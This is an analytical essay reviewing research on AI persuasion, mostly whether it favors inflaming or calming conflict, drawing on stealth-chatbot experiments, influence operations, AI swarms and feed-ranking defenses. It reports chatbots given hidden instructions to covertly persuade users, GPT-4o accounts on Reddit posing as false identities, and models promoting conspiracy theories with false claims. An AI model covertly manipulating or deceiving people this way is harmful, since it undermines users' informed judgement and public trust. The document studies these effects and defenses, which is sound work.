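Velez and colleagues measured how much of AI's persuasive power remains in everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The others had the same chatbot without those instructions. In the final survey, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

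Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open conversation shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Stealth persuasion shifted it by one point, which could easily be chance.

Part of the gap arises because many participants never saw an argument. The stealth chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, although the researchers had picked the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI itself. After five weeks, two-thirds of the stealth group had not seen an argument about it. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still reached the end without seeing UBI mentioned. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer opportunities. Abortion came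 up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

The hidden arguments had less effect than the open conversation, more because each contact was weak than because some people were never reached. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the arguments reached, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So failing to reach people roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of each contact cut it by another factor of five. The sentences about UBI in a stealth conversation came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the survey. Among people whose conversations gave an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours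 before the survey, the same calculation gives 0.14 SD, about twice the figure for the full sample, though these people may have differed in other ways.

The chatbot could persuade people once they were talking about the right subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. For some of them, it had hidden instructions, similar to those in the main experiment, to present social media favorably. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

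People with the stealth chatbot also found it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week. A company that tried this on its customers couldn't make its chatbot argue more forcefully without making the attempt to persuade them easier to notice.

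The experiment used an economic policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and it didn't measure hostility. Velez and colleagues expect stealth to do even worse on more polarized subjects. That is reasonable for changing people's positions, but inflaming them may work differently. The stealth chatbot always had to contradict its user, whereas one meant to inflame could agree with an angry user and go further. Stealth might therefore be more useful for inflaming conflict than for reducing it, but nobody has tested this.

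The experiment does show that an advantage in paid conversations can reverse in everyday ones. In the open conversations, the AI moved UBI's supporters against it by 0.42 SD and its opponents toward it by 0.22 SD. The stealth chatbot moved supporters against it by 0.022 SD and opponents toward it by 0.057 SD, probably because arguments for UBI were easier to work into a conversation than arguments against it. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and the stealth estimates are tiny, so the result needs to be replicated. But if it holds, the nearly equal effects of promoting and debunking conspiracy theories in paid conversations are a poor guide to which would be more persuasive in ordinary ones.

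### The 73 people who would talk to a chatbot

In August 2026, a news feature in *Science* reported on an attempt by Yale researchers to get people to talk politics with an AI. According to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), the researchers advertised on Facebook to 8,000 people and offered a dollar to anyone who would take part, but only 73 had a conversation of at least two turns.

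The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). An advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot appeared to 8,253 people on Meta's platforms. 102 people wrote at least one message, and 73 wrote at least two. Most of the other 8,180 probably scrolled past the ad, as people do with nearly all ads, rather than considering an invitation to discuss politics and declining it. The result is better read as the cost of recruiting people through ads than as a measure of how many are willing to talk to an AI.

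Chen and colleagues calculated that price for three ways of finding people to talk to, and compared it with a campaign video that YouTube viewers can't skip:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per vote gained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | $100 |

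Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, so with the $1 offer, about 98% of the money went on getting someone to start talking. AI has nearly eliminated the cost of the persuader's time, which used to be the main obstacle to persuading people one at a time, but it has not changed the cost of getting their attention.

The chatbot's apparent advantage over video ads depends on the researchers' assumption that a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot conversation keeps 100%. They acknowledge that this is lopsided. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. At 14%, a vote gained by video would cost about $7, and chatbots would look expensive by comparison.

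Chatbots are also harder to scale. A chatbot that talked to every American on the survey site would gain about 5,500 votes, while showing the $1 ad to half of all American adults would gain about 57,000. Although better models wouldn't make anyone more likely to click, they could gain more votes per conversation. Chen and colleagues found their chatbots about as persuasive as campaign ads, but in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven newer models were more persuasive than such ads.

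Both teams in the town would pay these prices. Inflaming ads would have to attract more people for the same money to support the premise about access, but no study here compared the two. Outrage does get more shares and replies, and people dislike talking to an AI that plays a political opponent, though less than they dislike talking to a human one. But a calming ad can offer a dollar, a quiz or a funny video instead of a debate with an opponent.

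This would be one of the cheapest gaps to fill. Researchers could run two ads for the same harmless chatbot, one promising to reveal what the other side is up to and one promising to explain how that side thinks. If 1% of people responded to one ad and 1.3% to the other, about 20,000 views of each would be enough to detect the difference, by a rough calculation. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid, those views would cost less than $500.

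### The case that AI persuasion is missing

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and on social media and found almost none. Its influence should be visible somewhere if machines can out-argue champion debaters and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them.

Tadepalli's main example is the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if their ads had won people over late in the campaign, the Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

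That argument is weaker than it looks. Polls already reflect any persuasion that happened before they were taken, and they can be wrong for many reasons. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. Most importantly, AI-generated ads use AI to make ordinary advertising cheaply. They can't answer a viewer's objections, so they don't test the ability that let AI beat the debaters.

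Campaign texting is a closer test of how AI persuasion reaches people outside experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that give a chatbot approved material and have it text voters to learn what they care about or to change their minds. One chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot because he wanted voters to feel listened to.

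Tadepalli cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that means 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. He considers this far from powerful. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, conversations with a median length of 14 minutes produced large shifts in opinion, so a few hundred longer exchanges could matter in a local race. But an hour of texting may contain only a few messages, and the voters who reply may already be supporters. The reply rate measures how many voters the campaign engaged, and the effect of the conversations on votes is unknown.

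Deception was also less conspicuous than many had feared. Kotran quotes a field report on the midterms from Harvard's Ash Center, which found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters" as of late October. This is useful evidence that no prominent fake fooled millions of people, but it doesn't rule out deceptions that were small or came in the last days before the vote. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers who met at Georgetown University just before the election still regarded AI's effectiveness as an open question.

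Others reach a similar conclusion in different ways. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for good purposes as well as bad ones. Linch's low estimate of AI persuasion, written for Forethought, rests on the same lack of visible effects, though Linch allows for some notable exceptions.

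If they are right, AI persuasion currently does little to inflame people or to calm them. The question of which use has the advantage would then be much less urgent, though still open.

### Influence operations and AI swarms

Governments that want to stir up trouble abroad have more freedom than campaigns, since they can lie and don't have to face the voters. OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In its first report, in 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

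An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 got some of its stories past real editors, which the earlier operations had not achieved. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that legitimate outlets were publishing them. But the number of stories doesn't show how many people read them, whether readers believed them, or whether they made anyone more hostile.

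In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned about a different kind of operation, the AI swarm, in which large numbers of AI-run accounts coordinate and could make a fringe opinion look popular. In *Weaponising AI* (2026), Olejnik likewise expects automated personas to keep consistent identities across platforms and election cycles.

The stealth experiment is little help in judging this danger, because a swarm doesn't need to persuade people with arguments. If people conform to the outrage they believe others feel, as Brady's research suggests, a resident who sees hundreds of furious posts from apparent neighbors might become angrier without finding any of them convincing. The same technique could make moderation look popular. In either case, the accounts have to get their posts in front of real people, which the early operations mostly failed to do. The documented operations are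 so far weak evidence for the warning, which is a forecast of what such accounts could do.

### Why the persuasion might be there anyway

One reply to Tadepalli is that investigators find only the operations that fail. Olejnik wrote in January 2026 that, to his knowledge, no government agency or platform systematically identified large AI-driven influence operations. OpenAI can see what people do with its own models, so its reports may overrepresent operators who were careless enough to use them, and the low Breakout scores may not be typical. This reply works best for small or local effects, because an operation that greatly increased hostility would shift public opinion, and somebody would try to explain the shift even if nobody found the operation.

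It may also be too early to judge. Campaigns had barely used AI-generated ads before 2026, and their first attempts may have been clumsy. But experience and better models will help only if they get people to pay attention, and persuasion itself may have less room to improve than people assume. Huxiu reports that the sociologist Robb Willer thinks human persuadability is closer to its ceiling than to its floor, after thousands of years of people studying how to persuade one another.

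A third possibility is that people will supply the attention themselves by asking chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. About 5.75% involved politics, public policy and social issues more broadly. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and in all of these political conversations the user has already raised the subject.

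Covert persuasion seems to work much better when people have already come to the chatbot about the topic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people browsed a catalog and chose an e-book they would actually receive. A chatbot that promoted certain titles changed which books they chose, and one version had instructions to hide the promotion. The shoppers had come to pick a book, so the chatbot didn't have to steer the conversation toward books. A resident who asks a chatbot which school should close is in much the same position.

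Linch also describes one case of AI persuading people in ordinary online discussion. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed minds. They also used false identities, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical and, partly for that reason, more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow the rules either.

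The Reddit study shows that AI can persuade people who are neither paid nor told that they are in an experiment. The study also fits Simon's argument, because everyone who posts on that forum has asked others to argue with them. AI appears to persuade people well when they have already agreed to listen, which is uncommon in a bitter quarrel.

### What deception gains

Two teams with the same model may differ in what they are willing to do with it. A team trying to inflame a conflict can invent facts, pretend to be a neighbor and seek out the angriest residents, tactics that a team trying to calm it usually has reasons to avoid.

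False identities make arguments little more persuasive. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. It told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale right afterward and 0.02 points five weeks later, neither distinguishable from zero.

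A false identity helps persuaders reach people. The Zurich accounts would have had a much harder time on a forum for human debate if they had disclosed what they were, and few editors would knowingly publish a news story from Iranian operatives. The freedom to use false identities is probably the inflaming team's most useful one, because getting attention is the hard part. The calming team could also use them but has more to lose if exposed, since residents would have good reason to distrust the next appeal for calm. Exposure might even help the inflaming team, by convincing each camp that the other had hired liars. No experiment has measured these effects of exposure.

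Inventing facts helps more in some disputes than in others. Being allowed to lie made GPT-4o much more persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, most of which were false, but telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive about ordinary policy. The inflaming team would gain most from lying when the other camp has done nothing very bad.

Tailoring a message to someone's age, job or politics seems to add little, as both Simon and Olejnik note. But choosing whom to contact could matter far more if a few residents are much easier to provoke than the rest.

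Model refusals hinder only the inflaming team, since developers have no reason to stop a model from calming people down. But this protection is inconsistent, because some models refuse to promote conspiracy theories and others comply. The Brennan Center for Justice, where Ahmed works, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about elections, but that most of them couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had generated themselves. Platform rules against fake accounts have a similar weakness, because they restrict people who obey them far more than people who don't.

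Secret persuasion by an AI company would be easier to catch than persuasion through fake accounts. A company's chatbot can influence people only through its answers, so Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly ask it the same questions and watch for a political shift. That wouldn't work on an operation that runs its own model behind fake accounts.

### Who has a motive

Many people had a reason to persuade in 2026, but the record shows much less about how many wanted to inflame. Candidates want votes, companies want sales, and governments want to weaken their rivals. Some of them gain from anger, and political leaders in particular can have an incentive to polarize. But Deck's figures count ads by who paid for them, so they don't separate AI-generated ads that attack an opponent from those that praise a candidate's record on roads. Some AI persuasion also had a different aim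 from inflaming people, such as Parsi's chatbot, which was supposed to make them feel heard.

Some of the largest actors have a motive to avoid conflict. A chatbot company that quietly inflamed its users would risk losing them, as the stealth experiment suggests. The chatbots that pushed back against election conspiracies did so for everyone who asked, so people trying to reduce conflict didn't have to buy ads to reach those users. To test the premise about motive, researchers would have to sample AI-assisted messages from campaigns, governments, charities and companies, measure whether each raises or lowers hostility, and weight it by how many people saw it.

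### When a few people are enough

AI-powered persuasion could favor inflaming conflict even if inflaming messages are no more effective on average than calming ones. One violent person can start a crisis, so preventing one requires that nobody becomes violent, and the inflaming side could succeed by persuading very few people.

Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking someone over the schools this year. The chance that nobody does is

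(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the chance of at least one attack is 63%. Now suppose the calming team talks to every resident and halves the risk that each will become violent. The chance of an attack falls to 39%. If the inflaming team then finds ten people and raises each one's risk to 5%, it climbs back to 64%. Ten conversations have undone the work of 10,000.

That result comes mostly from assuming that the calming team halves a person's risk, whereas the inflaming team multiplies it by 1,000. If the inflaming team could only double the risk for each of its ten people, it would make almost no difference. So the argument needs evidence that some people are close enough to violence for a message to lead them to commit it, and that somebody can reach them. The calming team may also be able to find and focus on those people, though they may be the least willing to talk to it.

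The argument also covers only some kinds of conflict. A lone attacker can burn down a school, but a riot takes a crowd and winning an election takes many votes. Average hostility doesn't depend on reaching a threshold, although a single attack could raise it throughout the town.

The asymmetry exists even without AI. After rumors about 5G spread in 2020, a small number of arsonists did a lot of damage to telecommunications equipment, though most people who heard the rumors did not set any fires. It is much less clear whether AI makes the asymmetry worse. The Gavalas case is little help, since it looks more like a private delusion than a conflict between groups. The experiments on conspiracy theories offer some evidence in the other direction, because the very large shifts the argument depends on were more common after debunking than after promotion. However, the participants were undecided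 about a belief and had not been selected for being prone to violence.

Researchers would learn more by starting from known attacks and threats than by running larger surveys, which won't answer the question. If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, a survey of 10,000 people would include about one of them, who might not answer honestly. With legal access to chat records, researchers could compare people who carried out attacks with similar people who made threats and then stopped. They could check whether people in each group had discussed the idea with a chatbot and, if so, whether it had encouraged or challenged the idea.

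## Modeling the contest between inflaming and calming

Most experiments have measured one part of the contest at a time, and often for one side only. To combine the parts, we can write each team's total effect on the divided town as a product:

total effect = contacts bought × share who attend × shift per contact × fraction that persists × spread multiplier

The spread multiplier is 1 for a private conversation and, as in the reach formula, 1 / (1 − R) for a post where each exposure leads to R more. The balance is the inflaming team's total divided by the calming team's. If this ratio is above 1 when both teams have the same budget and technology, persuasion is offense-dominant. Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates on a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it.

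Because the factors multiply, several modest gaps can produce a large one. If two teams have equal budgets and pay the same price per contact, they buy the same number of contacts. If inflaming contacts were 20% better on each of the other four factors, the balance would be 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. A 20% gap is easy to miss. For example, the confidence interval in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues is consistent with promoting conspiracy theories having up to a third stronger effect than debunking them.

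A factor near zero can outweigh all of these gaps. If only 1% of residents attend, a conversation that moves each listener by one standard deviation (SD) moves the town by 0.01 SD on average. Attendance that low will usually decide the contest if only one team faces it, but if both teams face the same rate, it shrinks both totals without changing the balance between them.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. If half the town is easy to persuade but never clicks on an ad, and the other half clicks but never changes its mind, average attention and the average shift are both above zero, so the formula predicts an effect where there is none. A team also can't combine the reach of a viral post with the persuasiveness of a conversation, because no single contact has both.

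### Open and hidden persuasion

The experiment by Velez and colleagues on a universal basic income (UBI) supplies figures for both kinds of persuasion: 0.36 SD for one open conversation and 0.034 SD for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, averaged over everyone who had the chatbot. If a share u of the town accepts an open conversation, the two have equal effects when

0.36 × u = 0.034, so u ≈ 0.094

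Open persuasion therefore needs about 9.4% uptake to match hidden persuasion of everyone. Uptake of Chen's paid conversation was just under 1%. At 1% uptake, open persuasion shifts the average by 0.0036 SD, about a tenth of the effect of hidden persuasion.

The break-even uptake could be anywhere up to 19%, because the 95% interval for the hidden effect runs from about zero to 0.069 SD. It also depends on how long the open effect lasts. Velez and colleagues measured that effect right after the conversation, and they dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small. In Chen's experiment on immigration, 57% of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If we assume the open effect fades by the same amount while the hidden persuasion continues, open persuasion would need about 17% uptake.

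Repeating the ads might help. Assuming each round drew another 0.9% of residents, the total would pass 9.4% after 11 rounds. But people who ignored the first ad will probably ignore the next one too.

Now suppose the inflaming team is allowed to hide its persuasion and the calming team is not. With 1% uptake, and if the UBI figures apply to hostility, inflaming has an advantage of about 9 to 1. This requires the inflaming team to control a chatbot the whole town uses. An AI company might have that control, but a team with an advertising budget would not. If the calming team controlled the chatbot and hid its persuasion, it would have the same advantage.

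When the calming team is open about trying to persuade people, it seems to lose more attention than persuasive power. In *Just the facts*, researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and debunking still lowered belief by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the standard version. Participants in the UBI experiment rated the open chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, but it still shifted their views.

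Both totals are small, because few people accept an open conversation and the hidden arguments are weak. Animosity in the megastudy had an SD of 20.5 points, so 0.034 SD is 0.7 points out of 100 and 0.0036 SD is less than 0.1. If only the inflaming team used hidden arguments, hostility would rise by about 0.6 points, roughly as much as American partisan animosity rose in an average year between 1978 and 2016.

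### How persistence and spread change the balance

Most of the missing data concern persistence and spread. The table below assumes that the teams are equal on contacts, attention and force. Equal force is at least consistent with the conspiracy experiments, though those experiments measured belief. The figures for calming come from experiments. After two weeks, 32% of the megastudy's reduction in animosity remained, while the effect of debunking had not measurably declined after two months.

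| Scenario | Inflaming effect left | Calming effect left | Inflaming reach ÷ calming reach | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and warmth fade equally | 0.32 (assumed) | 0.32 | 1 (assumed) | 1.0 |
| Same, but outrage spreads further | 0.32 (assumed) | 0.32 | 1.25 (assumed) | 1.25 |
| Lasting accusation, fading warmth | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.32 | 1 (assumed) | 2.8 |
| Same, but outrage spreads further | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.32 | 1.25 (assumed) | 3.5 |
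| Fading anger, lasting debunking | 0.32 (assumed) | 1.00 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Same, but outrage spreads further | 0.32 (assumed) | 1.00 | 1.25 (assumed) | 0.40 |

Changing the assumptions about persistence moves the balance nearly ninefold, from 0.32 to 2.8, and changes which team wins. A 25% advantage in reach decides the contest only when the teams are otherwise nearly equal. A much larger advantage in reach requires posts that are already spreading very widely.

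The most useful number we lack is therefore how much induced hostility remains after a few weeks. It probably depends on the message. If the inflaming team spreads a specific accusation and the calming team debunks it, both effects might last, in which case the balance would be about 0.9 before accounting for any difference in reach.

### When both teams reach the same resident

So far the two totals have been separate, as if each team talked to its own half of the town, but many residents would hear from both. In a review of persuasion research, Druckman lists competition and time among the settings that shape a message's effect.

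The conspiracy experiments show that simply adding effects together can give a very inaccurate prediction. In Study 1, adding the separate effects of promoting (+13.6 points) and debunking (−12.1) predicts a net rise of 1.5 points after both conversations. But people who heard the theory promoted and then corrected ended up 5.8 points below where they started. Conditions favored that correction, so the 7-point difference is probably larger than it would be in the town.

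At the other extreme, suppose that whoever spoke to a resident last determines what the resident feels. Then only each team's share of the contacts matters. If 60% of contacts are inflaming and they arrive at random, about 60% of residents will be angry at any given time, whether the two teams together make a thousand contacts a month or a million. Neither team could make its gains permanent by spending more.

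Messages may work differently when people hear both sides at once. In Druckman's experiment, a correction about the other party had no effect when people also saw reasons to doubt it. A calming message may therefore work better as a reply to a rumor than alongside one.

The calming team may also benefit from replying early. Right after a crisis, there is little evidence against a new conspiracy theory, but *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* suggests that appeals to critical thinking and humility can still work because there is also little evidence for it. That advantage may disappear once the inflaming team has had time to invent evidence.

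### Why people in power might want a divided public

The two teams have fixed goals, one to inflame conflict and one to calm it. People in power usually want particular policies instead, and conflict may be a means to those policies or a side effect of pursuing them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what distribution of public opinion would suit those in power if AI made opinion cheap to change.

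In the model, an elite, meaning whoever governs, chooses between two policies in each period. Which one it prefers depends on circumstances that may change. It needs the support of at least half the public, and it gains H if it gets its preferred policy. It can pay to shift public support. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. A shift costs the same in either direction.

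Suppose the town council will close one of the two schools this year and may have to reconsider next year. The council and 80% of residents now want to close the older school, but there is an even chance that next year the council will prefer to close the other one. H is 1, and a shift of x costs 10x². These numbers are all invented.

If the council does nothing now and later changes its mind, it will have to move 30% of the town to reach an even split, at a cost of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. The council changes its mind half the time, so the expected cost is 0.45. If it instead spends 0.1 now to reduce support to 70%, the later shift costs only 0.4, or 0.2 on average, which brings the expected total down to 0.3. The council therefore does better by dividing a town that already agrees with it, because a more divided town costs less to move in either direction.

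Kunievsky proves that this holds generally for a single elite. Whenever the elite changes public opinion, it moves opinion toward an even split, including when the number of periods is unlimited. Even a council that always wants what is best for the town has this incentive.

Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion makes a single elite divide the public faster. But the proof lowers only today's cost and holds the future value of each level of support fixed. If AI makes persuasion permanently cheaper, preparing for a change of mind also becomes less valuable. In the example, halving all costs leaves the council's best target at 70% but changes which towns it divides. If support starts at 90%, the council leaves it alone at the original cost but reduces it to about 77% at half the cost. This fits Kunievsky's simulations, in which cheaper persuasion leads elites to intervene from a wider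 range of starting points.

### When rivals prefer a united public

The incentive can reverse when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An evenly split public is easy for the next government to win over, so the current government may prefer a majority so large that its rival won't find it worth overturning. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

With the same invented numbers, the rival will spend at most 1 to change the policy, which is enough to move about 32% of the town, so a majority of 82% is safe. A council with 70% support can reach 82% for about 0.14. It has a 50% chance of still wanting the protected policy next year, so the protection is worth 0.5 and the council buys it. Starting from an even split, reaching 82% would cost 1, which is more than the protection is worth.

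As persuasion gets cheaper, the council needs a larger majority to be safe, about 95% at half the cost. If the cost falls below 4x², even unanimous support isn't enough, because the rival could move half the town for less than 1. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, expensive persuasion can therefore keep society cohesive, while very cheap persuasion leads to an even split. If AI made persuasion cheap enough, competition between elites would no longer protect the public from this incentive.

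The result applies to hostility only indirectly, because Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean how evenly people are split on one question, not how much they dislike each other. A town split 50–50 over a school might be friendlier than one split 95–5 where the majority treats the minority terribly.

The assumption that opinions stay where the elite puts them is harder to accept, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on policy attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months. If the council moved support from 80% to 70% and its influence faded that much, support would have returned to 78.5% by the next decision. The expected saving would be about 0.04, less than the 0.1 it cost. By a rough calculation, the council would do best to move opinion by only about two points. When effects fade quickly, there is little to gain from preparing the public far in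 advance.

The model also assumes that shifting opinion is equally hard in both directions and for all rivals, so it can't show whether inflaming is easier than calming. It is more useful for the premise about motive, because it shows why people in power might have a reason to divide the public even if they gain nothing from anger. That reason is strongest for a government that expects to change its mind, since a party that has wanted the same policy for decades has much less need for flexibility.

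### What changes when both sides spend more

If both teams double their budgets and nothing else in the formula changes, the ratio between their totals stays the same, but the difference doubles. A small advantage can therefore do more damage when both teams spend more.

The other factors probably won't stay the same, because campaigns reach the easiest people first and repeated messages may add little, as happened when researchers combined calming treatments. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the third of participants whose earlier chats seemed to offer the most openings for universal basic income had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the hidden chatbot didn't persuade them more. Higher spending favors inflaming if calming reaches its limit first, but the reverse is equally possible.

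Spending more on the model itself also has diminishing returns. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points, an improvement both teams could buy.

The result may be different if the outcome is violence, where a single failure matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss missile defense, in which interceptors sometimes miss and can't fill the sky without getting in one another's way. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

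E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. When both sides fire equal numbers, hits rise in proportion to A, so more investment always helps the attacker.

Calming conversations may also work only some of the time. Suppose each volatile person the inflaming team contacts has a 1% chance of attacking someone, and a calming conversation prevents 80% of those attacks. If each team makes 100 contacts, the expected number of attacks is 0.2, and if each makes 1,000, it is 2. To keep the number at 0.2 when the inflaming team makes 1,000 contacts, the calming team would need to make between two and three for each inflaming one. This pattern holds only until the inflaming team runs out of volatile people, which could happen quickly in a small town.

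### Separating AI's effect from the medium's

A balance above 1 wouldn't by itself show that AI favors conflict, because the medium may already favor outrage. To isolate AI's contribution, we would divide the balance with AI by the balance without it. A result of 1 would mean that AI hadn't changed the balance.

Garfinkel and Dafoe write that technology can shift a balance by creating a new form of conflict, changing how well a given investment works, or increasing how much people invest. Hidden persuasion through a personal assistant is a new form, though so far it looks weak. Newer models became more persuasive in both directions, which suggests that AI's effectiveness has changed the balance little. In Chen's immigration experiment, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, compared with 56% for a video of a human, so talking to an AI didn't make persuasion last noticeably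 longer.

AI could most plausibly change the balance by lowering costs. With a $1 payment, Chen and colleagues spent about $2.59 to start each conversation and five cents to run the model. If a human had done the talking instead, for an assumed ten minutes at $15 an hour, the total would have been about $5.09. AI therefore cuts the cost roughly in half, which would help the calming team most if it relies on conversation and the inflaming team relies on posts.

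Suppose the balance in the town was 3 before chatbots, and AI lets the calming team hold twice as many conversations but changes nothing for the inflaming team. The balance falls by half, to 1.5, so persuasion in the town still favors conflict, but less than before. If AI also doubles the reach of the inflaming team's posts, the balance returns to 3.

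## Using AI to reduce conflict: what the evidence supports

Companies and governments have to choose defenses before anyone knows whether AI persuasion favors inflaming conflict. A sensible choice depends on whether anyone has tested a defense outside the laboratory, who would see it, how long its effects last, and how easily an opponent could use the same method to inflame conflict.

How well a defense works also depends on where it acts. It can act on the source of a message, by changing what a model will write, or on the channel, by changing what a feed shows. Neither requires people to agree to a conversation. Debunking chatbots and replies to hateful posts have to persuade people one at a time, so they face the low uptake and quickly fading effects that weakened calming efforts in earlier experiments.

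### Models that decline to mislead

In the conspiracy experiments, a model that kept to the truth was much worse at promoting the theories than one that was free to lie. A truthful model protects everyone who uses it, as long as its developer keeps it truthful. But the participants were paid and the experiments measured belief, so the results don't show how much truthful models would reduce hostility.

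Developers' written policies already partly do this. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, rules out deceiving or manipulating users. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories, often with false claims, when Costello and colleagues instructed it to. A policy is weak evidence of what a model will do, so outsiders have to test the model to find out.

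Until April 2025, OpenAI also tested models for persuasion before releasing them. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside hazards such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion when it revised the framework, and said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

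There is a reasonable case for the change. A persuasive model does little harm without an audience, and a company can only see users building one after release. But investigations start after the damage, and they miss anyone who runs another company's model. Testing a new model on 2,000 people would also be cheap, at about $5,000 based on the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on a survey site. OpenAI could publish how well each model inflames and calms people even if the result never delayed a release.

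Whatever a company's policy, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans harmful systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

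The requirement of significant harm makes the law narrow. A hidden campaign that left a town slightly angrier would probably escape it, because regulators would have to show that deception changed people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. They would have a stronger case against a system that talked someone into violence. Neither the law nor a developer's policy does much about a foreign operation running an open model on its own computers.

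### Changing what feeds show

Feed ranking has better field evidence. Both Piccardi's experiment and the longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge made partisans slightly less hostile, and the benefit could last as long as the new ranking stays on.

Both experiments used browser extensions, so neither needed a platform's permission. According to Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*, Piccardi's team has released its code so that other researchers and developers can build their own ranking systems. But an extension only affects people who install it. If 2% of the town did so and each felt two points warmer, as in Piccardi's experiment, average hostility would fall by 0.04 points. If the platform made the same change, the effect could be fifty times as large, and it would also reach people who would never install such a tool.

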